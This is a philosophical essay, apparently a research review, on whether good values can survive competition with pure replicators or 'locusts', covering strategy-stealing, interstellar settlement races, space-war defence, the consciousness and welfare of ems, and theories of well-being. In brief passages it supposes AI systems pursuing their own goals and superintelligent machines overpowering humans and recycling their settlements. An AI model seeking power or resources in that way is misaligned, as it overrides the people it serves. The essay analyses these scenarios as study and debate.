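In that bargain, Christiano thought, people who set out to do good might produce most of the value even with 1 per cent of the resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large, happy populations. If nobody aimed at a good world, most resources might go to automation that experiences nothing, or to minds that crave survival and feel no joy. So the argument offers hope only for values that somebody deliberately pursues. It gives no reason to expect things that people enjoy without planning for them, such as jokes, to last unless some patient planner wants them to.

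### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gave the idea a name and a more exact form. Christiano imagined that AI systems with their own goals controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans controlled the other 99. Suppose the humans split into 99 equal groups, and each could gain influence just as well as the AI systems could. Because all 100 parties would be in symmetrical positions, none should expect a larger share than any other, so humans should keep 99 per cent on average. Christiano credited this reasoning to Jessica Taylor. The name comes from game theory, where one can sometimes prove that a player is not at a disadvantage by showing that the player could copy any winning strategy the opponent had.

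The assumption, applied to values, is that agents who want good things have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. For example, two planners might each start with one star system, one wanting happy lives and the other wanting paper clips, the stock example of a worthless goal. For a million years both would build factories, launch probes and deter attacks, and an observer could not tell which was which. When no unclaimed territory remained, each would have about half of everything, and one would start building homes while the other built paper clips.

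A pure replicator does not quite fit this pattern. The paper-clip planner copies its machines only to have more paper clips later, so it too must eventually stop expanding and use its resources to make them. A pure replicator values the copies themselves, so it never has to stop. This gives it no advantage while both are expanding, and once the territory is full it could go on copying within its own borders without harming anyone else. It becomes dangerous if agents that never intend to stop can expand faster, or can take territory that others have already settled.

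### A race between the stars

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models space settlement as a process in which "seeds" travel to "oases" around stars and grow into colonies, which launch new seeds towards oases further out. No one can enforce property rights in an oasis that nobody has reached. Under these conditions, the colonists near the frontier will be those whose way of life let them sustain the highest average speed, since all others will have fallen behind.

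Average speed includes the stops:

average speed = distance between oases ÷ (travel time + time spent at each oasis).

Suppose oases lie 10 light-years apart and seeds travel at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Colonies that wait 30 years before launching move the frontier 10 light-years every 50 years, while those that wait 20 years do so every 40. After 100,000 years the slower lineage has travelled 20,000 light-years and the faster one 25,000, so everyone at the frontier belongs to the faster one. A longer stop can still help if the colony uses it to build faster seeds. But staying only because life at the oasis is pleasant never helps a colony compete, and using up the oasis to gain a little speed often does. Hanson (2008) adds that this outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and that if they do not, selection will determine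 their goals and habits.

Selection is strong in the model because the frontier makes so many stops. A frontier that advances 10 light-years at a time needs 100 million hops to cover a billion light-years, and each hop adds a round of selection. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg points out that settlers who cross long distances directly would go through only a few generations, which gives selection far fewer chances to act. He does not treat this as a complete answer, because the long-range plan that he and a colleague had worked out was not designed for speed, and competition among the settlers might change it. He also finds that when two groups of the same species race and can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. This is a problem for the symmetry argument, in which a group with 49 per cent of the resources can expect about 49 per cent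 of the universe.

In a post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman argued that richer values would barely slow a civilisation in such a race. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with happy, interesting lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out self-replicating probes, which need engines, fuel, factories, star maps and a large store of technical knowledge. An instruction to start producing welfare once the expansion is over might add a billionth to the stored data, and since data make up a small part of a probe's mass, it might slow the probe by a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, which is far less than the effect of meteorites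 and uneven gaps between stars.

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years, and the race ends long before a handicap of a trillionth matters. In an endless universe without that limit, even so small a handicap would eventually decide the race. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead and would have closed off everything beyond. Shulman also expected error correction to keep the instruction intact from one probe to the next.

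The Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed, as long as this left them with more in the end. As the reachable universe filled up, extra speed would gain them less and less, and they could stop burning resources while plenty remained. Shulman noted that an even split without waste would be half as good as the Eudaimonians having everything, which is far better than losing nearly all of it.

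In a comment on Reflective Disequilibrium, Hanson accepted the reasoning, provided that the patient side controlled a large part of the frontier at the start, but he thought the strategy demanded a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter doubted that anyone would pay to include the instruction, since plain replicators are simpler and benefit the builder just as much. Shulman answered that launching probes takes a huge mobilisation, and that few people would support a plan to fill space with Locusts. That seems right if a public decides, but a small group with cheap launchers would not need public support.

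The same commenter asked whether the probes might suffer, with each failed probe dying of something like starvation. Shulman replied that they would have little room for computing equipment, and the commenter agreed, adding that it would be on standby for most of the journey. Brian Tomasik takes the wider risk of suffering from space colonisation more seriously in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. He estimates a probability of about 70 per cent that humans or posthumans, if they colonise space, will cause more suffering than they prevent. One reason is that advanced computers may run vast numbers of processes similar enough to pain to count as suffering, and their owners may care more about profit and power than about preventing it. The figure is a personal estimate and leaves out happiness, so someone who counts happiness could accept it and still welcome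 colonisation. But Tomasik's concern makes a Eudaimonian victory less reassuring, because people with broadly human values could win the race and then use the resources they gained cruelly or carelessly.

### Rivals who want the race

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the problem in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* He thinks humans cannot compete as workers in the long run, but he sets that question aside. Human values could remain powerful after AI systems had taken over the labour, just as a parent who hires a security guard does none of the guarding, but the guard acts on the parent's values by protecting the children. The remaining question is whether the values themselves are a handicap.

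Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. One is the problem of an arms race, in which both sides would rather keep small arsenals and spend the money on something else, but each builds more because the other does. A race to settle space between the planner who wants happy lives and the planner who wants paper clips has the same structure, since both would prefer to burn fewer galaxies along the way. Both sides therefore have a reason to want an agreement, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them make promises that others can trust.

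Agreement fails against a party that wants the race. Locust-like values, in Carlsmith's sense, treat growth and the consumption of resources as ends in themselves. The paper-clip planner would gladly agree to stop burning galaxies, since a burned galaxy yields no paper clips. A locust has nothing to gain from such a deal, because burning galaxies is what it wants to do. (Carlsmith came to regret the word, which likens these agents to pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.)

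The harm that locusts could do in this way depends on how much territory a burned galaxy buys. Suppose that locusts and their rivals would otherwise split 100 galaxies evenly, and that for each galaxy they burn, locusts reach r galaxies that their rivals would have had. If they burn everything they get,

locusts' total = 50 + r × locusts' total = 50 ÷ (1 − r).

If r is 0.01, locusts end up with 50.5 galaxies and the others keep 49.5. Locusts get about 56 if r is 0.1, and all 100 if r is 0.5. Agents with richer values want to use galaxies, so they would defeat their purpose if they copied the locusts and burned one galaxy to gain a tenth of another. If r were above 1, everyone would gain by burning galaxies and locusts would have no special advantage. Shulman in effect predicts that r will be small for most of the race, at least once probes travel close to the speed of light and little empty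 territory remains. Carlsmith uses a 1 per cent gain in speed per galaxy as an illustration, but regards the physics as unsettled.

### Other possible disadvantages

Carlsmith also lists moral rules as a handicap. A planner who will not lie or steal has fewer strategies available. Some winning strategies may also require the very suffering or tyranny that the planner wants to prevent. Liberal societies have done well against their rivals for about a century, but Carlsmith observes that this is a small sample of possible political arrangements. But agents who keep their word are easier to trade with, which could be a considerable advantage among parties who expect to deal with one another for a long time.

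Good agents may also have dependants to protect. Biological humans are fragile and need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas the paper-clip planner has nobody to look after. A civilisation with a galaxy's resources would need only a trivial share of them to shelter its humans. The greater danger is that an enemy could threaten those humans to extract concessions worth far more than their upkeep.

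Preventing value drift also takes resources, which agents who don't mind what their successors value can save. Protecting an instruction stored in a probe takes little, thanks to error correction, but minds that learn can change without any copying error. Carlsmith suspects there is a steady pressure towards valuing power or growth for its own sake, since agents who begin to do so may gain a slight edge over those who want them only as a means. Christiano saw the same weakness in organisations. It may be the most serious of these problems, because it could turn Eudaimonians into Locusts without any outside rival.

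Persuasion could also matter if some values are easier to spread than others, but it is unclear from the argument which values those would be. A member of the audience raised this point about the whole list, asking why the assumption, if it fails, should fail in favour of bad values. Bad agents can also have rules, dependants and things they refuse to destroy. Carlsmith conceded that it was a little unfair to search through all possible values for one that beats the good ones. Real competition might never produce that rival.

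Another listener thought the assumption was obviously false, since someone whose only goal was to solve a very hard mathematical puzzle would behave differently from everyone else. Carlsmith agreed that it cannot hold for all values, and recommended starting with one's own values and looking for specific weaknesses. A third listener suggested that competition might reward goodness, as markets reward firms that give customers what they want. But markets respond to customers in proportion to what they can spend. Two unconscious agents, one that wants staples and one that wants paper clips, could both gain from trade in an economy where nobody feels anything.

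In a comment on the talk, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research said he thought defence was about 80 per cent likely to have the advantage in space. He concluded that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose perhaps 20 per cent of the future's expected value. That figure follows if all the value is lost when attack has the advantage and none is lost when defence does. Greenblatt still saw a case for precautions, which would be essential if attack turned out to be stronger and sensible while nobody knew.

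He also named two dangers that the 20 per cent leaves out. The first is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a different physical state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If agents could trigger it, a small group could ruin the universe, however well others defended themselves. The second is a rush to launch probes, which would penalise people who wanted to think first about what the probes should do.

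### Attack and defence between galaxies

Greenblatt's 80 per cent was a guess, but physics is relevant to it. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers a war between two civilisations, one controlling all of the Milky Way and the other all of Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Millidge concludes that an attacker would need far more mass and energy than a well-prepared defender.

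Rob Wiblin explained the reasoning in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. A laser beam gives no warning, but an attacker 2.5 million light years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes as long again to arrive. It can hit a star or planet, whose path is predictable, but will almost certainly miss a habitat that changes course at random. Projectiles moving at 90 per cent of the speed of light can steer towards such habitats, but the light from their launch arrives roughly a quarter of a million years before they do. A defender need only push them slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching them. Invasion ships have to slow down, so they must carry fuel for braking, and their bright exhaust reveals them.

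The defender has to scatter its population in advance across billions of moving habitats, which use energy less efficiently than collectors built around stars. Agents with richer values would therefore give up some of the energy they could otherwise enjoy in order to be safe. In *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous reviewer disputes several steps in Millidge's physics but accepts that the conclusion may still hold. Torres, by contrast, drew on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue in Nautilus that colonising space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely.

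Millidge allows for exceptions. A young civilisation that has not yet dispersed would be easy to destroy, and an attacker who hated the other side might fight at a loss. Locusts that simply want to consume resources could be another exception, since they might not mind a ruinous war. Those that want growth would lose from one, as the paper-clip planner would. Even so, if defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a prepared neighbour of similar size should survive an attack by locusts.

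A strong defence also makes speed more important. If whoever settles a galaxy first can keep it, as Wiblin expects, then a few million years of settlement will largely decide who owns the universe, and any galaxy that locusts reach first is permanently lost to everyone else. If attack is stronger, arriving early matters less, but everyone must keep arming, and the patient planners may never be able to safely use what they have saved. Agents with richer values do best if defence is strong and burning galaxies adds little speed.

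Even then, they keep only the share they have when settlement begins. Hanson and Bostrom feared competition among uploads, which would take place before settlement, on one crowded planet where neighbours are close enough to seize each other's property. Patience could help there too, but only people who already plan that far ahead and can trust their copies to do the same.

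## How bad would a world of replicators be?

Suppose the patient planners fail, and beings selected only for multiplying end up with everything. Their world would be as worthless as an empty universe if nobody in it felt anything, and worse than that if its inhabitants suffered enough. It would be positive but poor if their lives were worth living but far less good than lives can be. Or it might be good, however strange it looked to people now.

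Which of these four verdicts is right depends partly on what kind of replicator wins. Carlsmith said in his talk that he suspected a world of locusts would contain more than the usual picture of a mindless substance turning planet after planet into more of itself. Locusts that want to consume galaxies must build spaceships, solve new problems and beat other locusts, so they would keep becoming more intelligent for as long as it helped. A listener replied that a superintelligence could just start a blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible, but thought rivals would eventually make intelligence necessary. If so, fierce competition would tend to preserve intelligence, and mindless replicators would be more likely where little competition remains.

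### Would anybody be conscious?

Intelligent beings might not be conscious, meaning that they might have no experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Carlsmith compares consciousness to the holidays that a very demanding employer would abolish. Competition would eliminate consciousness only if being conscious used more resources than it helped a being gain.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, conclude that engineers could make machines as intelligent as they liked without experiential awareness, a grasp of what is happening here and now as opposed to what is remembered or imagined. Mammals need this awareness because they plan by imagining what might happen, and they imagine with the same brain circuits that process real sights and sounds. Much older reflexes, such as fight or flight, are wired to those circuits,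 so an animal that could not tell an imagined predator from a real one would keep fleeing from its own thoughts. Machines have no such reflexes, so on this argument they do not need the awareness that keeps those reflexes in check.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The paper leaves open whether awareness in its sense involves feeling, so a machine without it might still have experiences. A machine also has to separate fact from imagination, whether or not it has reflexes. A robot that mistook a planned bridge for a finished one would drive into the river. An em would inherit the reflexes along with the rest of the brain, so the argument applies only to heavily edited ems.

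The opposite view is that consciousness comes with being an intelligent agent that can reflect on itself. Carlsmith treats this as an open possibility. *Systems Explaining Systems* (2026) defends a version in which consciousness emerges when systems learn to represent and interpret one another's activity. If the view is right, competition could remove consciousness only by removing abilities that a successful replicator needs.

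Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, take a position between the two. They hold that intelligence and consciousness are separate in principle, but that the features used to identify consciousness in theories of it overlap closely with those that general intelligence requires. They describe this claim as speculative and highly contested. The claim also concerns general intelligence, and an economy of narrow modules like Bostrom's outsourcers might need very little of that in any one place.

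Chandaria and colleagues sort theories by the level of description each treats as decisive: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its surroundings. This ordering helps in thinking about selection because competition rewards behaviour and efficiency. Anything at a deeper level survives only if it is the most efficient way to produce the behaviour. The table below takes its descriptions of the theories from *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) and adds what each would imply for a mind under pressure to lose whatever doesn't help it compete.

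| Theory | What consciousness depends on | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | A mechanism that broadcasts information to many specialised parts | Survives in workers that combine many skills, but not in single-task modules |
| Recurrent processing | Loops that rework the system's data | Survives if loops save hardware; on a stricter version, only minds that perceive things qualify |
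| Attention schema | A model of the mind's own attention, used to control it | Survives where workers must choose what to attend to |
| Higher-order thought | Representations of the mind's own states | Survives where it pays to check one's own thinking |
| Integrated information | Causal powers of the whole that do not reduce to those of its parts | Depends on the hardware, which buyers choose for other reasons |
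| Biological views | Close similarity to living organisms | None, because minds on computers never had it |

Attention schema theory gives the clearest reason for hope. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) explains that, under this theory, a creature without an attention schema could still pay attention unconsciously but would control its attention less well. A worker that lost its schema would then be worse at its job, at least if the job was varied.

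Whether global workspace theory suggests that replicators could be conscious depends on how broadly one applies it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a network of two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, which meets the theory's functional criteria. On an ambitious reading of the theory, such a structure is evidence of consciousness wherever it occurs, so even a very simple replicator might have some faint experience. A more cautious reading covers only creatures like humans and has no implications for replicators.

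According to integrated information theory, selection can even increase consciousness. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) reports simulations in which simple creatures evolved over 60,000 generations to find their way through mazes, and the better-adapted creatures had more integrated information in their brains. But in this theory, consciousness depends on the physical machine rather than the program it runs. An em on a conventional computer would therefore experience next to nothing, however faithful the copy, yet would work just as well as if it were conscious.

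A reader of the website Econlib argued in a comment that anyone able to emulate a brain would know enough to keep the intellect and delete the self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that one could cut out to do this and leave the rest working. The reader agreed, but pointed out that researchers with emulations would have an unlimited supply of minds to experiment on. Hanson's answer is good for the first emulations but gets weaker as those experiments accumulate.

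### Would the work hurt?

If the replicators are conscious, we also need to know how their lives feel. In a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reposted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2017), Bostrom warns against imagining how we would feel in an em's place. An em's mood would be easy to adjust with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood produced the most work.

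Nobody knows which mood that is. People today mostly call themselves happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that moderate happiness was useful to hunter-gatherers, though it may not be useful to ems. Cheerfulness may have spread because it signalled good health and good standing, in which case it could disappear once nobody needed the signal. Bostrom suggests that a sullen, anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might be best for most jobs. He imagines a runner on a steep treadmill, with aching muscles, whose next break will be death, in 49 years. He also imagines ems free from illness, working with joyful eagerness in virtual palaces that cost almost nothing to provide. He does not claim that either is likely.

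The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whom Chandaria and colleagues cite, warns that conscious machines could bring an explosion of suffering, because they can be copied and run at high speed. Happiness could multiply for the same reasons. Copies feel whatever the original mind feels, so a small change in the most productive mood could turn a very good world into a very bad one.

In the long run, pleasure and pain might both disappear. Bostrom notes that they may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial agent, which could instead act on an explicit ranking of outcomes. The inhabitants of such a world might be conscious but never feel good or bad, and someone who cares only about pleasure and pain would then consider that world worthless.

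### Beauty, love, knowledge and variety

Carlsmith gives a general reason for pessimism about everything else that people value. If two things differ, optimising hard enough for one will not preserve the other for long, even if the two used to go together. The strength of this argument depends on the particular good.

Knowledge should do best, since anyone who builds spaceships needs physics and engineering. But competition preserves only knowledge that helps replicators compete, so they would have little reason to find out, for example, what dinosaurs sounded like.

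Love is more vulnerable to competition. Carlsmith argues that competition gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak, even if it rewards cooperation, which some people hope would preserve friendship. People would still treat colleagues well if those colleagues could return a favour, so the part of love that resembles a good business relationship would survive. But someone who looks after a parent with dementia gets nothing back that selection would reward.

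Beauty also overlaps only partly with usefulness. Evolution made gazelles beautiful while selecting for speed and survival. Carlsmith observes that missiles and factories also result from intense pressure to perform, but are not especially beautiful. He doubts that beauty and usefulness coincide often enough to rely on.

A world of replicators is more likely to stay varied than the picture of one design filling the universe suggests. There may be no single best competitor, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three can persist. A world of replicators might then resemble an ecosystem that keeps changing. The value of that variety would depend on what varies, since many kinds of parasite would add less than many kinds of music.

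Carlsmith compares a locust future with nature today, which some people admire and others think contains far too much suffering. He thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be really bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply accept it.

### Hanson's ems

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) gives the most detailed description of a highly competitive future. Hanson's ems are much closer to present humans than locusts are, because he assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks to them. That assumption rules out Bostrom's outsourcers, at least for the period Hanson describes. This period lasts only a year or two for humans, but thousands of years for typical ems, who run about a thousand times faster.

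Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time scientists have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks. All copies of one original human form a "clan", and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Their members are as elite as today's Olympic champions and heads of state. They trust their clan more than people now trust their families, and rely on it for finance, politics and advice about life.

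Hanson's ems work perhaps 12 hours a day. "Spurs" do most of the work. These copies are made at the start of a working day and end or retire when it is over. Hanson expects ems to accept this ending as calmly as Shulman's copies would. Ems still have love and friendship, and many still have sex, though competition may weaken the desire for sex, art and parenthood.

Hanson thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. They need not suffer hunger, sickness, dirt or exhaustion. They would spend their leisure in spectacularly beautiful virtual surroundings, and nearly everyone around them would be equally poor, so they would feel little shame about it. Productive people also tend to be happier. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant objected that ems indifferent to comfort would outcompete those who cared about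 it. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

Some of these comforts would reach very few ems. In *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes how an employer could give an em a holiday every day, make a thousand copies each morning, work them for 24 hours and delete them. Each copy would remember a life of constant holiday and start work in a good mood. But there would be 1,000 days of work for each day of holiday. Suppose the holiday is worth +10. If a day's work is worth +1, the total is +1,010, and if it is worth −1, the total is −990. Happy memories help only if they make the work feel better, so the total depends almost entirely on whether ems enjoy their jobs.

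### Would employers torture ems?

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that Hanson had greatly overstated how well ems would live. In Caplan's view, employers could threaten ems with pain, exhaustion or sudden death, and would have to carry out some of the threats to be believed. Hanson had argued that pain must be a poor motivator because advanced industries hardly ever use it. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if their employers used pain, but an em might be unable to.

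Caplan also asked why employers would not copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a later post, he described a scenario in which most people would not see ems as human and the law would not treat them as human. Humans would choose which brains to copy and into what circumstances. An employer could make a few dozen copies, offer them life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved and then demand the same from every other copy under threat of torture.

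*Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, answers that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour. Ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people in the world, and nobody motivates such people with beatings. Caplan replied on Econlib that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not flee, did very complex work under threat of execution and built the bomb quickly.

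Hanson's fullest reply is *Oarsman Pay Parable*. A boss who can see each rower in a galley can whip the slow ones. If the boss sees only when the ship arrives, the whip is much less useful, because weather and luck also affect the journey and a rower who works harder may be punished anyway. Complex jobs are like the second case. Workers notice things the boss cannot see, and they have many hidden ways to do damage if they are angry. An employer could test copies of an em to learn what it can do in general, but not what it should have done about a particular customer. Fear also makes it harder to think. Hanson adds that docility tends to accompany neuroticism, which lowers productivity.

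Hanson has the stronger argument about skilled work. One success under Stalin does not show that terror produced it, and the scientists may have had other motives. But Hanson's evidence about today's best workers comes from people who can resign, so it does not show how they would work if they could not.

Hanson's claims are also consistent with a great deal of misery. In *The Future of Slavery*, he accepts that the threat of pain plausibly made plantation slaves produce more, and that full control might be efficient in some em jobs. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen 2016) disputed some of the history in that post. If the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every such job. In an economy of a trillion ems, even 1 per cent of jobs would mean ten billion slaves, more than all the people alive today.

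Ems' own reports may not settle how they feel. Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, but their choice to go on living might not show that they find life worth living. Lineages that often used the right would leave fewer copies, so selection could remove the willingness to die without removing the misery. Similarly, if an employer picks workers because they never complain, their silence is poor evidence that they have nothing to complain about.

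Caplan himself was not troubled by any of this. He does not think ems would be conscious, so torturing them would hurt no more than shredding paper, while humans would grow extremely rich. He and Hanson therefore rate the same events very differently. By Caplan's account on Econlib, Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humanity dies out without reaching the em stage, a 5 to one in which it reaches that stage, and a 4.9 to one in which it does but biological humans die out a year later. Caplan called human extinction the worst thing that could ever happen.

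### Would ems have anything left besides work?

Alexander's worry was almost the reverse of Caplan's. He accepted that ems might be conscious and happy, and admitted it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where everyone loves working 18 hours a day. He was disturbed by how easily employers could make ems feel this way. An antidepressant can already suppress sexual desire. Stimulants already improve concentration, and an em has no body for them to harm. An employer could apply a precise version of these effects to all workers at all times, so that their minds never wandered.

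Alexander also asked what would happen if employers controlled the reward centres of their workers' brains. Such workers would never want to think about anything except their task. He saw hardly any difference between an economy of such workers and what he called the Ascended Economy, in which automated companies mine, build and trade only with one another, and no person benefits. He was not even sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

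Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks produce more, and this does not seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex help to maintain. Alexander had a demanding job as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his free time, so employers would want to copy someone like him more or less unchanged. Hanson also pointed out that many of the people we most admire are workaholics, and that it would be odd to find value only in their hours off.

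This last point is a good one. A surgeon or novelist absorbed in work is not living a worthless life, and Alexander moves too quickly from a lack of interesting thoughts to doubts about consciousness. But breaks that are kept because they raise output will be no longer than output requires. Hanson's argument covers only the early em era, and he says he offers no long-term assurances. One commenter noted that the incentive to edit ems would be strong, because an em that did the same work with 10 per cent less computing power could take over an entire industry, and its developer could collect a share of the wages.

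### Three theories of well-being

People who agreed on every fact about the replicators could still disagree about how well the replicators' lives were going. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

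| World | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicators that feel nothing | Worthless | Worthless, or good if unfelt desires count | Worthless, or slightly positive if unfelt achievements count |
| Replicators that want only to copy themselves, succeed, and are in pain | Worse than nothing | Good | Probably worse than nothing, if pain is on the list of bad things |
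| Replicators that want only to copy themselves, succeed, and enjoy it | Good | Good | Poor but positive |
| Ems as Hanson describes them | Good | Good | Good, though short of leisure |
| Ems working under torture | Worse than nothing | Worse than nothing | Worse than nothing |

Theories of well-being disagree most about replicators that want only to copy themselves and succeed. On a simple desire theory, their lives are nearly perfect because their only desire is fulfilled, whereas most humans die with many desires unfulfilled. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the theory. Its defenders can reply that only informed desires count, meaning those a person would keep after learning about the alternatives. But a replicator that had learned everything about music might still want only to copy itself, since selection could have made that desire firm enough to survive the knowledge.

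Humans in pain nearly always want it to stop, which is one reason the theories usually agree about torture. But a being that wanted only to copy itself would not want its pain to end. Some philosophers think a sensation counts as suffering only if the one who has it dislikes it, and on their view such a being could not suffer. Others think agony is bad because of how it feels, whatever anyone wants. So two hedonists could disagree about the same replicator.

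Success is also harder to achieve than the example implies. Once the hardware is full, the population is constant, so each replicator leaves on average one surviving copy. If each wants at least two, no more than half can succeed. A world of pure copiers could satisfy nearly everyone while it was expanding, then leave most of them frustrated for the rest of its history unless they were content to be replaced.

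On an objective-list theory, contented copiers have some achievements and much practical knowledge, but no art and no friendships except useful ones. Their lives therefore rate as poor but positive, though the exact rating depends on how much the missing goods matter. Someone who thinks no life can be good without love will rate the copiers much lower than someone who thinks achievement can make up for its absence.

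Some people would still call a world of poor lives good if it contained enough of them. Suppose that ten billion humans have lives worth 50 each, and a trillion replicators have lives worth 1 each. Anyone who judges by total well-being should prefer the replicators, whose total is a trillion against the humans' 500 billion. Anyone who judges by the average should prefer the humans, because their average is 50 times higher. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take seriously the possibility that mass-produced digital minds could together benefit on a vast scale.

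Adding up in this way assumes that every copy of a life counts in full. If a million ems from one clan spend the same happy hour on the same task, a hedonist will normally count a million happy hours. Someone who values variety may think that the millionth adds very little, and would then rate Hanson's thousand clans far below a smaller population in which everyone was different. But it would be hard to discount repeated happiness without also discounting repeated suffering, and few people would accept that the millionth identical hour of torture hardly counts.

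## Are human limits valuable in themselves?

According to hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, how good a life is depends on what it contains. On these theories, limits such as being unable to copy oneself or dying at eighty do not in themselves make a life better. They can matter only because of what they make possible or prevent. Yet Sotala, in an answer on LessWrong, treated limits as the dividing line between the two futures. Whether that is right depends on what each limit does.

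A constitutive limit is one that some good could not exist without. The rule that bishops move only diagonally is an example, since chess would not exist if every piece could move anywhere. A protective limit has no value of its own, but it keeps selection from eliminating a valued trait. The sea around New Zealand did this for the kakapo, a heavy flightless parrot that could nest safely on the ground while the water kept out rats and stoats. A bridge to Australia would have harmed the kakapo only if predators had crossed it.

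We can tell the two kinds of limit apart by imagining that a limit is removed in a world without competition, where nobody can lose their place to a faster breeder. If some good still disappears, the limit was constitutive, and removing it was a loss in itself. If a good disappears only once selection acts, the limit was protective, and how much removing it matters depends on how likely selection is to act. A limit can be both, and many, such as our inability to regrow teeth, are neither.

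A limit is constitutive of a good if the good cannot exist without it. Losing such a limit can still be worth it if the gains are large enough. People can also easily mistake a limit that usually produces a good for a constitutive one. For example, hardship often makes people patient, but if a happy upbringing could make them equally patient, then patience does not require hardship.

### Sotala's six limits

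Sotala listed six limits in roughly increasing order of severity. The mildest is limited power over oneself. People might one day know the best strategy for satisfying all their desires and have the willpower to follow it. They would then always take the one reasonable action in each situation, so they might no longer feel that they had free will. They would gain a great deal, since nobody would relapse into drinking or waste an afternoon they had meant to spend writing, but without temptation they would lose the satisfaction of overcoming it. The limit is therefore constitutive of a good, but a rather small one. The threat to freedom is doubtful, since a mother who could not bring herself to abandon her child is no less free than one who has to think about it. Sotala was not very worried about losing this limit either.

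Separate minds are a much clearer case. Sotala imagined technology that passes thoughts directly between brains, until large groups join into a single entity that coordinates far better than ordinary humans can. If its members also shared their memories, there might be no persons left, only a mass of merged consciousness. Loneliness and misunderstanding would end. But friendship needs at least two people, as do giving a present, forgiving an insult and telling a joke to someone who doesn't know the punchline. If two friends merge completely, their friendship logically must end, however contented the resulting mind may be. Friendship doesn't necessarily need a separate mind for each body, though, since a thousand group minds could still befriend one another. And a link that only helped friends understand each other faster might deepen their friendship.

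If people could edit their desires, they could cure depression, addiction and irrational fears. Sotala worried that they would also raise their mood a little at a time, each step making permanent bliss more appealing, until they did almost nothing. Competition does not drive this process, and people who did almost nothing would probably compete badly. The inability to edit desires is therefore not protective in the strict sense, but it similarly blocks a process that would remove valued traits.

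Human limits may also be part of what makes grief and love what they are. Suppose a widower knows he could switch off his grief at any moment. Every morning he would be grieving by choice, and he might come to feel that he was only performing it. On the other hand, people who are free to divorce still love their spouses, and few of us think love was worth more where divorce was illegal. Love seems to depend more on steadiness than on being unable to leave.

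Our inability to build superintelligent machines is valuable mainly because it protects us. Such machines could bring great wealth and cure diseases, but Sotala feared that machines with no respect for human life or property would defeat those that wanted to protect humanity, and would then recycle human settlements as raw material. Even without that competition, there would be a smaller loss, because a capable enough machine takes away the good of being needed, however kind it is. A mathematician might spend ten years on a theorem that a machine could prove in a few hours. She could still enjoy the work and understand the result, but nobody would need it from her.

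Sotala thought that the last two limits, on outsourcing one's thinking and on copying the best workers, would be the most serious to lose. Under competition, copying would drive wages down to subsistence and outsourcing would leave minds empty, but without it both losses would be fairly harmless. Someone could rent a module to do their accounts and still talk, read and decide for themselves, without being overtaken by rivals who outsourced more. Copying would let a person survive an accident, or be both a violinist and a doctor. People might lose the sense of being irreplaceable, but identical twins do not seem to suffer much from this, and copies would grow less alike with every year they spent apart.

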